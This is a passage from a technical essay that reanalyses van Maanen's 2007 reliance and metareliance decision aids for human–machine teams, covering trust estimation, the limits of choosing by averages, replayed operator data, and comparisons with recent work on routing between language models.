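So discounting is useful only for agents that change, but rarely, and for very stable agents the error is highly sensitive to the exact factor. The button aid looks like a poor candidate for discounting because its scripted accuracy was fairly steady. The operator is a better candidate because he is trying to learn a pattern and may suddenly see part of it. This would favor a shorter memory for the operator than for the aid, but the 2007 paper describes a single factor.

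ElSalamouny and colleagues would prefer to model the changes directly with a hidden Markov model, and regard discounting as an ad hoc repair to a model that assumes a fixed success rate. They are right that discounting, unlike the rest of the estimator, has no derivation. But a hidden Markov model has many more unknowns, and a session of 101 trials provides little data for estimating them.

### What the estimates leave out

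A single success rate averages over cases that may be very different. Suppose an operator has worked out three of the five positions in the button pattern, where he is right 90% of the time, and guesses at the other two. He is right 67% of the time overall, and the aid is right 70% of the time. An aid with accurate estimates would follow itself on every trial and be right 70% of the time. Following the operator on the three positions he has worked out and the aid on the other two would raise this to 82%. The estimator can't support this policy because its inputs don't include the position in the pattern or any other feature of the case. Later models include such features.

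A confidence rating on each trial might be enough to separate this operator's guesses from his other predictions. The estimator has no input for confidence either, so a lucky guess adds as much to his record as a prediction he was sure of.

Since the aid keeps a separate count for each agent, it also has no measure of whether the two tend to be wrong on the same trials. This makes no difference to which agent is better on average. It makes a large difference to how much there is to gain from choosing well. Here are three possibilities, all with an operator who is right 52% of the time and an aid that is right 70% of the time:

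| How the errors relate | Trials where exactly one is right | Share of those where it is the aid | Accuracy of a perfect chooser |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator is right only when the aid is | 18% | 100% | 70% |
| The errors are independent | 49% | 68% | 86% |
| The two are never wrong together | 78% | 62% | 100% |

In the first case, the operator's predictions are worthless to the team and the aid should ignore them. In the third, at least one member of the team is right every time. The prediction estimates would be 0.52 and 0.70 in all three cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart. For the same reason, they can't be used to judge how far to trust an answer when the operator and the aid agree, because that depends on how often both make the same mistake.

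The four records also overlap. When an aid relies on itself trial after trial, its prediction and its reliance decision give the same answer, so two of the four records collect identical scores. The aid then cannot estimate how well it chooses separately from how well it predicts.

All of this assumes that the aid gets correct feedback after every trial. Occasional random scoring errors would have a limited effect. If one score in ten were wrong, the estimates would settle around 0.66 for the aid and 0.52 for the operator, so the gap would narrow from 18 points to about 14, but the aid would still rank higher. Errors that favour one side are more serious. If the operator decided afterwards what the right answer was, his record would look better than it should, and the aid could not detect this from the counts.

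Vague feedback can still be enough to estimate reliability. In Klos and La Poutré's 2004 simulations, 50 agents each had to report several features of their surroundings, and learned only what fraction of their report was correct. An agent that scored two thirds would add two thirds of a success and one third of a failure to the record of everyone who had supplied a value it used, and the reverse to the record of those who had suggested the opposite value. When agents had to report three features but could see only one, those working alone got 67% right, and those who could also ask their two neighbours got about 95%. The button aid could use the same fractional scores without changing its formulas.

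Klos and La Poutré acknowledged delayed feedback as a further challenge but didn't test it. If each result arrives 50 trials late, the aid has to choose using estimates that are 50 trials old. A small $\lambda$ doesn't fix this, because it can only favour the most recent results that have arrived.

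## The reliance rule and the metareliance rule

The aid turns its four trust estimates into decisions with two rules.

- Reliance rule (RDMM): if the operator's and the aid's predictions differ, the aid follows the prediction of the agent it trusts more as a predictor.
- Metareliance rule (MetaRDMM): if the operator's and the aid's reliance decisions differ, the aid lets the decision of the agent it trusts more as a chooser stand.

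When the predictions agree or the choices agree, the aid passes on the shared answer. The example at the start was trial 14 of one participant's session. Van Maanen reports that at that point the aid trusted the operator less than itself, both as a predictor and as a chooser, so it relied on itself and then kept its own choice.

Neither rule covers ties. The first trial is always a tie because both agents start with a trust of one third, and the tie lasts until exactly one of them is right. In the button task, exactly one is right on about half of trials, so a tie between the predictors should end quickly.

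Operators could also press a third button that neither agent had predicted, though van Maanen and colleagues found that they rarely did. When they do, the metareliance rule still works if it compares the answers the two choices lead to.

### Two running scores

Both rules are simpler than the Beta distributions behind them suggest. The 2007 papers don't point this out, but it follows from their formulas.

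The two agents' totals, $r+s$, are always equal, because both start at 3, shrink by the same factor and gain one point per trial. To compare the two trust values, the aid therefore needs to know nothing except the difference $D = r_{\text{aid}} - r_{\text{operator}}$. That difference starts at 0 and changes after each trial like this, where "correct" is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one:

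$$D \leftarrow \lambda D + (\text{aid correct}) - (\text{operator correct})$$

The aid follows itself when $D$ is positive and the operator when $D$ is negative. Here are five trials with $\lambda = 0.9$:

| Trial | Operator | Aid | $D$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | right | 1.00 |
| 2 | right | right | 0.90 |
| 3 | right | wrong | −0.19 |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | −0.17 |
| 5 | wrong | right | 0.85 |

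Only trials on which exactly one agent is right can change who leads. The others shrink the score towards zero.

This score does not depend on the prior or the width of the distributions, so a tally of wins would produce the same choices as the Bayesian estimator. The estimator is still useful if the aid has to tell the operator how accurate each of them has been, as in the feedback design.

The metareliance rule reduces to a second score of the same form, which compares the agents' choices:

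$$E \leftarrow \lambda E + (\text{aid's choice correct}) - (\text{operator's choice correct})$$

All this depends on the aid treating both agents alike. If it discounted the operator's past performance faster than its own, or lacked some of the feedback on one of them, the totals would differ and the prior could matter again.

How easily the lead changes depends on $\lambda$. If the operator is right 52% of the time and the aid 70%, $D$ averages about 1.8 in the long run at $\lambda = 0.9$. Two trials in a row on which only the operator is right would overturn a lead of that size. At $\lambda = 0.99$, $D$ averages about 11 by the end of a 101-trial session, and overturning that lead would take eleven such trials in a row.

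With $\lambda = 1$, the reliance rule is Follow-the-Leader, a well-known strategy that always takes the advice of the adviser with the best record so far. *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must* (De Rooij, van Erven and colleagues, 2013) measures such strategies by their regret, which is how much worse they do than the best single adviser in hindsight. Follow-the-Leader's regret is at most the number of times the leader changes. If one adviser is reliably better, the leader changes only a finite number of times, so the total regret stays limited however long the session lasts.

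The strategy fails badly when two advisers take turns being right, because it keeps switching to the one about to be wrong. Discounting doesn't fix this. If the operator and the aid strictly alternated, the aid would choose wrongly on every trial after the first for any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, although each agent alone would be right half the time. Real operators are unlikely to alternate like this, and discounting is meant for slower changes. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (2010) cites Freund and Hsu's observation that a learner using discounted scores will follow whichever adviser is currently best, if the lead changes slowly enough relative to the learner's memory.

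### The ceiling on choosing by averages

Suppose the operator's predictions are right with probability $p_o$ and the aid's with probability $p_a$, and neither probability changes or depends on earlier trials, as the estimator also assumes. Suppose also that the aid knows nothing about the present case. Whatever rule it uses, the past alone then determines the probability $q$ with which it follows itself on the next trial, and its expected accuracy is

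$$q\,p_a + (1-q)\,p_o \le \max(p_a, p_o)$$

A weighted average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers, so no rule of this kind beats always following the better agent. Knowing that the two predictions differ doesn't help. When they agree, both agents are right or both are wrong, so the agent that is better overall is also better when they disagree.

In the button task, expected accuracy can't exceed the aid's own 70%. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the reliance rule favors the less accurate agent on about one trial in eight, which lowers its expected accuracy to about 68%. So in a stable task the rule may well choose better than the operator does, but it can't beat the always-aid baseline, which follows the aid on every trial without a trust model. Unlike the baseline, though, the rule doesn't require knowing beforehand which agent is better.

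The rule can do better than either agent if their reliabilities change. Imagine an operator who is right 50% of the time in the first half of a task and 90% of the time in the second half, after he sees the pattern, and an aid that is right 70% of the time throughout. Each is right 70% of the time overall, but relying on the aid in the first half and the operator in the second gives 80%.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* defines the rational baseline as the score of the better agent, and the rational benchmark as the score of a perfectly rational chooser who sees the case and both recommendations. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the benchmark was barely above the baseline because the AI was so consistently better than people.

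The same paper's reanalysis of an experiment with law-school admission questions found much more room for improvement. People followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Following it on the wrong questions hurt their performance far more. An aid that compares overall records could correct how often people follow the AI, but it can't identify the questions on which they should.

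### What the operator's choice can add

Van Maanen expected the operator to choose better than the aid on a substantial number of trials, because the operator knows his own reasons. The aid has no access to those reasons, but it can detect that he looked at its prediction and then kept or dropped his own.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) defines the value of such a signal as how much better an agent could do by adding it to the decisions it already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that the value of AI assistance usually depends on the combined value of the human's and the AI's information, which benchmark scores for the AI alone don't measure. By this standard, the operator's choice is valuable to the aid if it sometimes gives the aid good reason to change whom it follows.

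The metareliance rule does use this signal, but crudely. Once the aid leads as a predictor, it always relies on itself, so its choice conflicts with the operator's only when he relies on his own prediction. When he relies on the aid, both choices get the same score. $E$ therefore reflects whose prediction does better when the operator relies on his own. The rule lets him do so if his prediction has beaten the aid's on more of those trials than it has lost, with recent trials counting more.

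This is a demanding test for a weaker predictor. With reliabilities of 52% and 70% and independent errors, only the operator is right on 15.6% of trials and only the aid on 33.6%. To beat the aid, he has to be more than twice as likely to hold out when only he is right as when only the aid is right. The table shows how accurate his choices would be:

| Holds out when only he is right | Holds out when only the aid is right | Accuracy of his choices |
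|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 61% |
| 60% | 40% | 66% |
| 80% | 30% | 72% |
| 100% | 0% | 86% |

The operator in the second row has some insight into when he is right. But his choices are worse than the aid's 70%, so the metareliance rule will overrule him nearly every time once it has enough evidence, and his insight is lost. In the third row, the rule will tend to let the operator's choices stand, including the bad ones.

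The ceiling argument applies here too. The final answer on each trial comes from one of three policies: follow the operator's prediction, follow the aid's prediction, or follow the operator's choice. If all three have fixed success rates and the aid selects among them using only past trials, it can't do better on average than the best of the three. In a stable task, a rule that compares two averages mostly settles on one chooser, rather than combining the best choosing abilities of human and machine as Van Maanen and colleagues hoped metareliance would.

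### Two kinds of case

To combine their abilities, the aid has to recognise when the operator's choice is the better one. Consider only the trials on which the metareliance decision matters, where the choices conflict and exactly one is right. Suppose these come in two kinds:

| Kind of case | Share of these trials | Operator's choice right | Aid's choice right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 80% | 30% | 70% |
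| Rare | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| All | 100% | 40% | 60% |

The operator's overall figure is $0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.40$, which leaves 0.60 for the aid. An aid that compares these averages lets its own choice stand every time and is right in 60% of the cases. If it could tell the two kinds apart, it would use its own choice in common cases and the operator's in rare ones:

$$0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.72$$

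Each time the operator wins a rare case, the aid's running score, $E$, falls by a point, but common cases are four times as frequent and push it back up. Keeping a separate score for each kind of case would solve this without changing the rule. Without discounting, the operator would have a 94% probability of leading in the score for rare cases after only five of them.

Recognising the rare cases may be harder. Suppose the aid identifies each kind of case correctly with probability $a$. If it follows the operator whenever it classifies a case as rare, its accuracy is $0.28 + 0.44a$. Without trying to recognise rare cases, its accuracy would be 60%. Trying therefore helps only when $a$ is above about 73%, and lowers accuracy when $a$ is below that. When $a$ is 80%, half of the cases it classifies as rare are actually common, and accuracy is only 63%. Getting close to the full 12-point gain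 requires near-perfect recognition.

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study the same structure in a general model, in which a person and an algorithm have different error rates for different kinds of input. In two of their examples, the person's average loss is 0.75 and the algorithm's is 0.50. For each kind of input, the combined system gives three quarters of the weight to whichever has the lower loss. When their strengths differ moderately between kinds of input, the combined system has a loss of 0.53, worse than the algorithm alone. When they differ more sharply, it has a loss of 0.45, better than either. The person's and algorithm's average losses are the same in both examples, so you can't tell from them whether combining the two would help.

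Some evidence suggests that real experts have knowledge of this sort. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared three radiologists with eight algorithms at detecting a collapsed lung in 500 chest X-rays. The radiologists were no better overall, but their answers correlated better with the truth than the algorithms' did among the 148 patients for whom all eight algorithms gave a positive answer. A system could recognise such a group in advance, because the algorithms' answers define it.

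The practical gain depends on which errors matter. The published rates imply that 106 of those 148 patients had the condition and 42 didn't. Calling all of them ill gives 106 correct answers, while the three radiologists gave 107, 97 and 107. Switching to a radiologist would clear some healthy patients but miss some ill ones, with little or no gain in correct answers. The radiologists clearly saw something the algorithms missed, but letting them decide for this group would be a poor way to use that information if all errors are equally serious.

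### Why confidence is not enough

An obvious way to get at the operator's knowledge is to ask how sure he is and follow whichever agent is more confident. This can go wrong even when both agents' confidence is perfectly calibrated. In the following example, two agents answer 200 yes-or-no questions:

| Number of questions | Agent A | Agent B | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | yes, 80% sure | yes, 80% sure | yes |
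| 30 | yes, 80% sure | no, 60% sure | no |
| 30 | no, 60% sure | yes, 80% sure | no |
| 20 | no, 60% sure | no, 60% sure | yes |

Each agent is right on 80% of the answers it is 80% sure of, 60% of the answers it is 60% sure of, and 75% of its answers overall. But following the more confident agent gives the right answer only 60% of the time, because whenever the two disagree, the more confident one is wrong.

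Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this is a general problem for yes-or-no questions. Any fixed rule that turns the agents' calibrated probabilities into an answer does worse than the least accurate agent in some situations, unless it essentially always defers to the same agent. Choosing well requires knowing how often an agent is right given both its own confidence and what the other agent thinks, but calibration only describes how often it is right given its own confidence.

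The theorem doesn't cover a chooser that learns from results. In the example, a record of which agent is right when they disagree, kept for each level of confidence, would soon show that it is always the less confident one, and following that agent would give 90%. Peng and colleagues argue that any guarantee requires data on both agents' answers together with the outcomes, unless something else is known, such as that the agents' errors are independent. The 2007 aid collects this kind of data on every trial, but its rules reduce the data to two totals.

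Peng and colleagues allow one exception, which is that it is safe to follow a calibrated agent when it is completely certain. This suggests giving one agent the decision and letting the other override only obvious mistakes, much like the operator's veto in the 2007 reliance design. That arrangement's safety depends on the operator using his veto only when he can't be wrong.

### Who judges the metareliance decision?

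The aid's reliance rule chooses whether to rely on the operator or on the aid, and its metareliance rule decides whose choice about that should stand. If the first rule's choices need checking, the second's may too. A third rule could check the second, a fourth could check the third, and so on.

Economists face the same regress when they model people who find it hard to work out what is best. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, describes someone who can take either $100 or a sum that depends on a difficult calculation, for instance $0 if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. He could do the calculation, but he may not know which of several methods is best. He could look for a way to choose a method, but he may be unsure how to do that as well. At each level he has new options and may be uncertain about those too.

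*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats this regress as a reason to reject reasoning about reasoning as a model of limited agents. Lipman is more optimistic. He proves that if the sequence is continued far enough, another level adds nothing to the description of the person's options and uncertainty. The levels are the economist's way of describing everything the person could choose from. The person picks what seems best to him and doesn't have to think through them all.

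The regress ends much sooner for the aid, because a third level would have the same information as the first two. Any stack of rules amounts to a single, more complicated rule for turning past results into an answer. The ceiling argument covers all such rules, so in a stable task the aid still can't do better than the best of the three policies.

Extra levels can also do harm, because each makes mistakes while it learns whom to follow. De Rooij and colleagues point out that using one learning strategy to choose between two others adds its own regret to that of the better one. In the worst case, this added regret grows with the square root of the number of trials. For two advisers and 100 trials, the standard guarantee for a well-tuned strategy allows about six extra errors, which could easily cancel a small improvement.

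A further level would be worth having if it added new information. For example, the aid could announce that it was about to overrule the operator, let him object, and keep a separate score of how often his objections were right. His objections would add information beyond his original choice if he objected only when he was especially sure, but not if he objected every time.

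## The 2007 test on recorded operator choices

In the 2007 test, Van Maanen and colleagues took the answers that 43 Dutch university students had already given in the three-button task and worked out what each rule would have chosen on the same trials, so no operator actually used either rule. Each student had done two runs of 101 trials, for a total of 86 runs and 8,686 trials.

Replaying the records makes the comparison fair, because it evaluates the operators' choices and both rules on the same predictions and correct buttons. It does not capture how the operators might have acted differently if the aid had also been choosing.

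### Scores on the trials that mattered

The team dropped the trials in which choosing between the two agents could not make a difference. This left two sets of trials, one for each rule.

In the first set, which covers 47.64% of all trials, exactly one of the two predictions was right. Operators picked the right prediction 58.65% of the time, and the reliance rule (RDMM) picked it 66.38% of the time. The difference is statistically significant (t = 4.98).

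The second set consists of the 22.04% of all trials in which exactly one of the two reliance decisions led to the right answer. A metareliance decision can help or hurt only on these trials. The operator's choice was right in 40.85% of them, and the reliance rule's choice was right in the other 59.15%. The metareliance rule (MetaRDMM), which picks between those two choices, was right in 59.80%. It did much better than the operators (t = 7.03), but its lead over the reliance rule could easily be due to chance (t = 0.24, p = .81).

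| | Exactly one predicted correctly | Exactly one relied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials | 47.64% | 22.04% |
| Operators' choices | 58.65% | 40.85% |
| Reliance rule | 66.38% | 59.15% |
| Metareliance rule | not given | 59.80% |

The larger t value is not evidence that metareliance adds anything. The second set excludes every trial on which the operator and the reliance rule did equally well, so much the same advantage is spread over fewer trials. The metareliance rule beat the operators by 19 points on these trials, but an aid with no metareliance rule, which always let its own choice stand, would have beaten them by 18.

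Percentages on selected trials also make the practical difference look bigger than it is. A lead of 7.7 points on 47.64% of trials is a lead of 3.7 points over all trials. In their other 2007 paper, the one that proposes the three designs, van Maanen and colleagues give overall scores that agree with this:

| | Operators | Reliance rule | Metareliance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 65% | 70% | 70% |
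| Second run | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| Both | 66% | 70% | 69% |

The two papers disagree about whether the students learned. The paper that formalizes the models reports no significant difference between a student's two runs and concludes that there were no measurable learning effects. The designs paper reports that the operators improved significantly, from 65% to 67%, and that neither rule changed significantly. The papers may have tested different scores, since the models paper mostly works with the selected trials. If the operators did improve, the reliance rule's lead shrank from about five points to about three within one session, and might have shrunk further with more practice. But because the scores are rounded to whole points, the lead could have shrunk by anywhere from zero to four points.

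The two papers also differ on which rule performed better. Metareliance is slightly better in the models paper and a point worse in the designs paper, and rounding doesn't quite explain the gap. The designs paper may have used an earlier version of the model, because it refers to the full description as still in preparation. Neither paper found a significant difference between the two rules.

The t values come from treating the 86 runs as independent and ignoring the fact that operators and rules faced the same trials. Only 43 students produced those runs, so this overstates the amount of evidence. But the reliance rule did choose better than these students. Its lead would still give a t of about 2.5, with p just under .02, even if a student's second run added no information to the first and the rule always did best where the operator did worst.

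### Always following the aid

Neither paper compares the rules with the always-aid baseline, but the published figures are enough to make the comparison.

In the first set, always following the aid's prediction would have scored 65.81%. The reliance rule scored 66.38%, which is 0.57 points more, or a little over half of one extra correct answer in a run of 101 trials. More than nine tenths of the rule's lead over the operators therefore came from following the better predictor most of the time, which doesn't require a trust model.

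Even the advantage of a quarter of an answer may be due to chance. In the kind of test the team used, the difference would have a t of about 0.3. A test that matched the scores run by run could be more sensitive, but it would need the individual scores. If the team tried several values of the missing discount factor and kept the one that did best on these recordings, that alone could produce an advantage of this size.

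The reliance rule was good at finding the better predictor. The aid's share of the first-set trials had a standard deviation of 12.44 points across runs. If the shares roughly follow a bell curve, the operator was the better predictor in about one run in ten. Someone who knew beforehand which agent would do better in each run, and followed that agent throughout, would have scored about 67%. The rule came close to that without knowing this in advance.

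This counts in the rule's favour, because the experimenters had expected the students to be about as accurate as the aid. The rule also finds the better predictor separately for each operator, though a short pilot would be an easier way to learn which agent is usually better.

### How accurate the students were

The same figures show how well the students predicted. In the first set, among trials in which only one agent was right, the aid was right in 65.81% and the operator in 34.19%. Multiplying each percentage by 47.64% gives its share of all trials. The experimenters had set the aid's accuracy at 70% on average, so subtracting the aid-only share from 70% gives the share of trials in which both were right.

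| Who predicted correctly | Share of all trials |
|---|---|
| Both | 38.6% |
| Only the aid | 31.4% |
| Only the operator | 16.3% |
| Neither | 13.7% |

The operators were therefore right on about 55% of trials (38.6% + 16.3%). These figures are approximate because they come from multiplying averages taken over runs. If the aid's accuracy on the recorded trials was slightly above or below 70%, the operators' accuracy shifts by the same amount and the gap remains 15 points. The 40 students who rated themselves in the related experiment were similarly accurate, at roughly 52%. The aid and the operator were both right on 38.6% of trials, almost exactly the 38.5% (70% of 55%) that independent errors would produce.

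The 15-point gap is a problem for the test, because the team meant its designs for tasks where neither the operator nor the aid is obviously better. The students scored 55%, so relying on the aid was the better choice on average, and the always-aid baseline was hard to beat.

The table also gives the score of a perfect chooser, who picks the right prediction whenever there is one. It is 100 − 13.7, or about 86%. Here are all the scores together:

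| Way of answering | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Operators' own predictions | 55% |
| Operators' final choices | 66% |
| Always following the aid | 70.0% |
| Reliance rule | 70.3% |
| Metareliance rule | 70.4% (69% in the designs paper) |
| Perfect chooser | 86% |

The operators' predictions were 11 points better with the aid than without it, but still 4 points worse than the aid's own. This pattern is common. In *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) reanalysed six clinical settings, and in all six the assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones but worse than the model alone. They argue that a joint workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the person alone and the machine alone. Joint work on a coding benchmark designed for collaboration did meet this standard.

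The 2007 papers tested their rules only against operators' choices. Under the stricter standard, which *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* also uses as its baseline, both rules perform about as well as the aid alone.

### The students' choices were better than their score

The students didn't necessarily choose blindly, even though the score of 58.65% on the first set was below the 65.81% for always following the aid.

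In the experiment with 40 students, people followed the aid in 52% of disagreements. Suppose the students here did the same. If they had picked those occasions at random, they would have been right on about 51% of first-set trials. They were right on 58.65%, so they must have stuck to their own predictions more often when those were right. Solving for the two rates gives the following:

- When only the operator was right, he kept his own prediction about 60% of the time.
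- When only the aid was right, he kept his own prediction about 42% of the time.

So the students had some sense of when they were right. They lost points because they relied on themselves too often, given how much worse their predictions were than the aid's.

This affects what we can conclude from the test about other operators. If students with the same two rates had reached the intended 70%, and errors were independent, exactly one agent would have been right on 42% of trials. The students would have chosen correctly on 59% of those, making their final answers right about 74% of the time. The reliance rule would have stayed near 70%, because comparing the averages of two equally good predictors doesn't improve accuracy. The operators might well have beaten the rule in the task the team meant to set.

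That is a guess, because nobody tested better predictors, and they could also be more stubborn or more humble. But it means the rule's advantage over the operators depends heavily on how weak these operators were.

### What metareliance gained

On the second set, the metareliance rule scored 59.80%, compared with 59.15% for always letting the reliance rule's choice stand. The difference is 0.65 points on 22.04% of trials, or 0.14 points over all trials, which is about one extra correct answer every seven runs.

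The most it could have gained is the operator's whole share of the second set, 40.85% of 22.04%, or 9.0 points. So metareliance captured 0.14 of the 9 points available, less than 2%. A perfect metareliance rule would have brought the final answers to about 79% correct. (This is lower than the 86% for a perfect chooser between predictions, because on some trials both agents chose the wrong prediction to follow.)

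Van Maanen writes in the dissertation's closing overview that metareliance was an attempt to take advantage of the operators' good choices, "but without result". The designs paper had called the lack of a difference surprising.

Part of the explanation is probably that the rule had very little to learn from. The two choices lead to different results on about 22 trials per run, and the rule has to learn who chooses better from the same trials it is supposed to improve. The operators did seem to differ. The reliance rule's share of the second set had a standard deviation of 18.28 points between runs, which suggests that the operator was the better chooser in about three runs out of ten. Always siding with the better chooser of each run would have scored about 66% in hindsight. Some of the spread between runs is noise from small numbers of trials, so a rule could really have gained less than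 this implies, perhaps four or five points on this set, and the metareliance rule gained 0.65 points.

The reliance rule faced a different situation, with about 48 informative trials per run and the same right answer in nine runs out of ten.

### Why the operators' good choices were no proof of an opportunity

The team bases its case for metareliance on the 40.85%. They tested whether this share differed from zero, found that it did (p < .001), and took this to suggest that leaving every choice to the aid isn't optimal. Van Maanen's overview describes the number of better human choices as "above chance".

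But zero isn't chance. Take an operator who tosses a coin on every trial, and an aid that always relies on itself. Their choices lead to different results when the coin lands on the operator's side and exactly one prediction is right. On those trials the operator is right 34% of the time, simply because that is how often his prediction beats the aid's. He has no insight at all, and his share would still pass a test against zero. (The sample sizes given for these tests, 48 and 22, seem to be the average numbers of trials in a run, so it's also unclear what the tests treated as an observation.)

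The real operators' 41% is somewhat above 34%, which fits the estimate that they had some insight. But it is still below 50%, so when an operator's choice conflicted with the aid's and one of them was right, it was more often the aid. To gain anything by relying on the operator, the aid would need to identify beforehand the conflicts in which the operator is more likely to be right.

Recent work on choosing between language models draws this distinction formally. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, study *routers*, programs that decide which of several models should answer a question. Applied to an operator and an aid, their two main quantities look like this. Let $R_o$ and $R_a$ be 1 when the operator or the aid is right and 0 otherwise, with averages $p_o$ and $p_a$. The gain open to a chooser who already knows the outcomes is

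$$G_{\text{out}} = E[\max(R_o, R_a)] - \max(p_o, p_a)$$

For the students this is 86.3 − 70.0, or about 16 points. A real chooser knows only some signal $Z$ before it decides, such as the operator's confidence or the position in the pattern. Let $\mu_o(Z)$ and $\mu_a(Z)$ be each agent's chance of being right given that signal. The most it can gain is

$$G_Z = E[\max(\mu_o(Z), \mu_a(Z))] - \max(p_o, p_a)$$

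Shihab and colleagues prove that $G_Z$ lies between zero and $G_{\text{out}}$, and that it is zero if the agent that is better overall is also at least as good for every value of the signal. A large $G_{\text{out}}$ therefore shows only that the agents are right on different cases. The 2007 test compared $G_{\text{out}}$ with zero, but metareliance depends on $G_Z$.

The button task allows a rough estimate of the second. Because the aid's errors were random, $\mu_a$ is 70% on every trial, whatever the signal. A chooser can only gain by spotting the trials on which the operator's chance is above 70%. Even a student who knew the whole pattern was right only about 90% of the time. Suppose the students knew the right button on some trials and guessed among the three on the rest. To average 55%, they must have known it on 38% of trials. A chooser that could identify those trials perfectly would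 follow the operator there and the aid everywhere else:

$$0.38 \times 0.9 + 0.62 \times 0.7 \approx 0.78$$

About half of the 16-point gap to the perfect chooser was impossible to close, because it came from lucky guesses and unpredictable aid errors. Closing the other half would have required knowing when the operator knew the answer, and the aid could judge that only by whether he kept his answer.

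Routers for language models run into the same limit, even with far more data. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models on four benchmarks, where a perfect chooser would have beaten the best single model by 10 to 31 points. The strongest router that saw only the question recovered between 7.5% and 14.4% of that gain. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) trained a router for 15 larger models that recovered about 9%, with a margin of error that included zero. When Chen instead gave a language model a short description of each model's strengths and asked it to pick one for each question, it always picked the model with the best average. Chen concludes that the question carries little information about which model will be right when the best ones disagree.

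The share of a perfect chooser's score that comes from luck varies from case to case. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (2026), models answered each problem 30 times. For one pair of models, the perfect-chooser score ranged from 95.2% to 98.0% depending on which single answer per problem was kept, while picking the better model for each problem gained only about 0.6 points. By contrast, in a check described in *The Routing Plateau* (2026), nine models each answered 5,000 questions ten times. Scoring each model by the majority of its ten answers left the perfect chooser close to its original 82.7%, far above the best router's 68.4%. Most of the possible gain in that case was stable, but the routers still failed to achieve it. The students answered each trial once, so their records can't be checked this way.

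### The team's explanations

Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that the operators did worse than the rules because people have limited attention and memory and weigh their own and the aid's successes and failures in a biased way. These limits and biases probably account for some of the loss, but the 40 students who rated both agents under-relied on the aid even though, on average, they knew it was better.

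They attribute the operators' good choices to each operator's knowledge of his own reasons, the same argument that led them to propose metareliance. The estimated rates of 60% and 42% support at least a weak form of this explanation. It also explains why their rule had trouble, since the rule learns only how often the operator's choices have worked, not why.

The researchers first asked whether an aid can make better reliance decisions than the operator, and they concluded that it can. That is correct for these students on this task. They also asked whether metareliance can improve these decisions further, but left that question for later research.

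### What a replay can't test

The replay assumes that the students would have made the same predictions with the rules running. For the metareliance rule, it also assumes that they would have made the same choices, which seem more likely to change once an operator can see that the aid is making its own choices and sometimes overruling his.

Later experiments give good reason to doubt that people's answers stay fixed. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether wildlife camera photographs showed an animal. An AI system had deferred on every photograph because it was unsure. People were significantly more accurate when a message told them that the system had deferred to them but did not reveal its prediction. The photographs were equally hard with and without the message, so replaying answers given without it would have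 misjudged the team's accuracy. Bondi and colleagues criticise earlier work on deferral for relying on such historical answers.

The mix of cases passed to a person can also affect their accuracy. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) had 226 people classify 150 images of galaxies that a model had passed on to them. When a large majority of the images belonged to one class, people became less accurate on that class. Pesenti and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect a more even mix and so doubt a long series of identical answers. The button task avoids this problem because the operator answers every trial, even when the aid makes the final decision. An aid that used the same rules to spare the operator some of the work would be exposed to the problem.

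Van Maanen and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ in live use and expect the difference to favour metareliance. If an aid makes most of the choices, operators may become complacent and perform worse. Under metareliance their own choices still sometimes count, so they might stay more engaged.

The argument is psychologically plausible, but it would have made little difference in this task. The aid's predictions didn't depend on the operator, so if he had stopped trying, the reliance rule would have followed the aid and scored about 70%, almost the same as with his input. For metareliance to do better, live operators would have to choose clearly better than these students did, and the aid would have to detect this within a few dozen trials. Van Maanen later tested a different aid with live operators, on a task closer to real surveillance work.

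## The drone experiment, in which the aid could take over the choice

The 2007 aid compared track records and had no model of what its operator believed. In the later experiment, the aid estimates how much the operator trusts each source of advice, calculates how much trust each source has earned, and intervenes when the two differ too much.

Van Maanen calls these figures descriptive trust, the aid's estimate of how much the operator trusts a source, and prescriptive trust, how much a rational observer of the same record would trust it. An operator who trusts a source more than its record warrants will probably over-rely on it. An aid that detects this gap could correct the operator's choice before it does damage, and could leave well-calibrated operators alone.

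Descriptive trust is harder to calculate than prescriptive trust because it requires a model of how people's trust changes with what they see. Prescriptive trust requires only a record of right and wrong answers.

### Two models of an operator's trust

Van Maanen, Mark Hoogendoorn and Syed Waqar Jaffry tested two such models. Both track how much an operator trusts each of several sources, which may include himself, and predict that he will rely on the one he trusts most.

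The *independent* model treats each source separately. After every result, trust in source $i$ moves part of the way towards the latest outcome:

$$T_i(t) = \lambda_i\,T_i(t-1) + (1-\lambda_i)\,(1 - p_i(t))$$

Here $p_i(t)$ is a penalty of 0 for a right answer, 0.5 for a near miss and 1 for the worst mistake, and $\lambda_i$ sets how slowly trust changes. If answers can only be right or wrong, the 2007 estimator reduces to this formula once its starting counts have negligible effect. The independent model therefore describes an operator who weighs evidence much as the 2007 aid does.

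In the *relative* model, trust in a source also depends on its competitors. The model keeps two quantities for each source, positive trust $T^+_i$ and negative trust $T^-_i$, and the operator's overall trust is the difference between them. After a good result, positive trust changes at the rate

$$\frac{dT^+_i}{dt} = \beta_i\Big[\eta_i\,(1-T^+_i) + (1-\eta_i)\,(\tau^+_i - 1)\,T^+_i\,(1-T^+_i)\Big]$$

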